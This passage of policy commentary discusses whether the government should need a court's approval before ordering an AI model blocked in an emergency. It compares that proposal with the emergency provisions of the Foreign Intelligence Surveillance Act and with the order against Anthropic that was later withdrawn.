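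The case for keeping the power is that some emergencies leave no time for a slower process. Suppose the government learns one evening that unidentified hackers are using a new model to break into hospital networks. A rule with public comment would take months, and even a court hearing might take days to prepare if the evidence is classified. If the model's developer refuses to act, a letter could stop much of the damage that night. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a court to approve the order first.

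Other national security laws let officials act first and go to a judge soon afterward. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General can authorize emergency surveillance without a court order but has to apply for one within seven days. If Congress had applied the same rule to AI models, Lutnick could still have sent his letter on June 12, but he would have had to take his evidence to a judge by June 19, 11 days before he withdrew the restrictions on June 30. Anthropic could have presented its own tests, and the judge could have examined classified material in private.

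The surveillance court has approved the great majority of applications, which critics take as a sign that it defers too much to the government. A court for AI orders might also defer too much, especially if it heard only from officials. It would be a better check if the developer could take part. Unlike the target of secret surveillance, a company that has just received a letter could easily do so.
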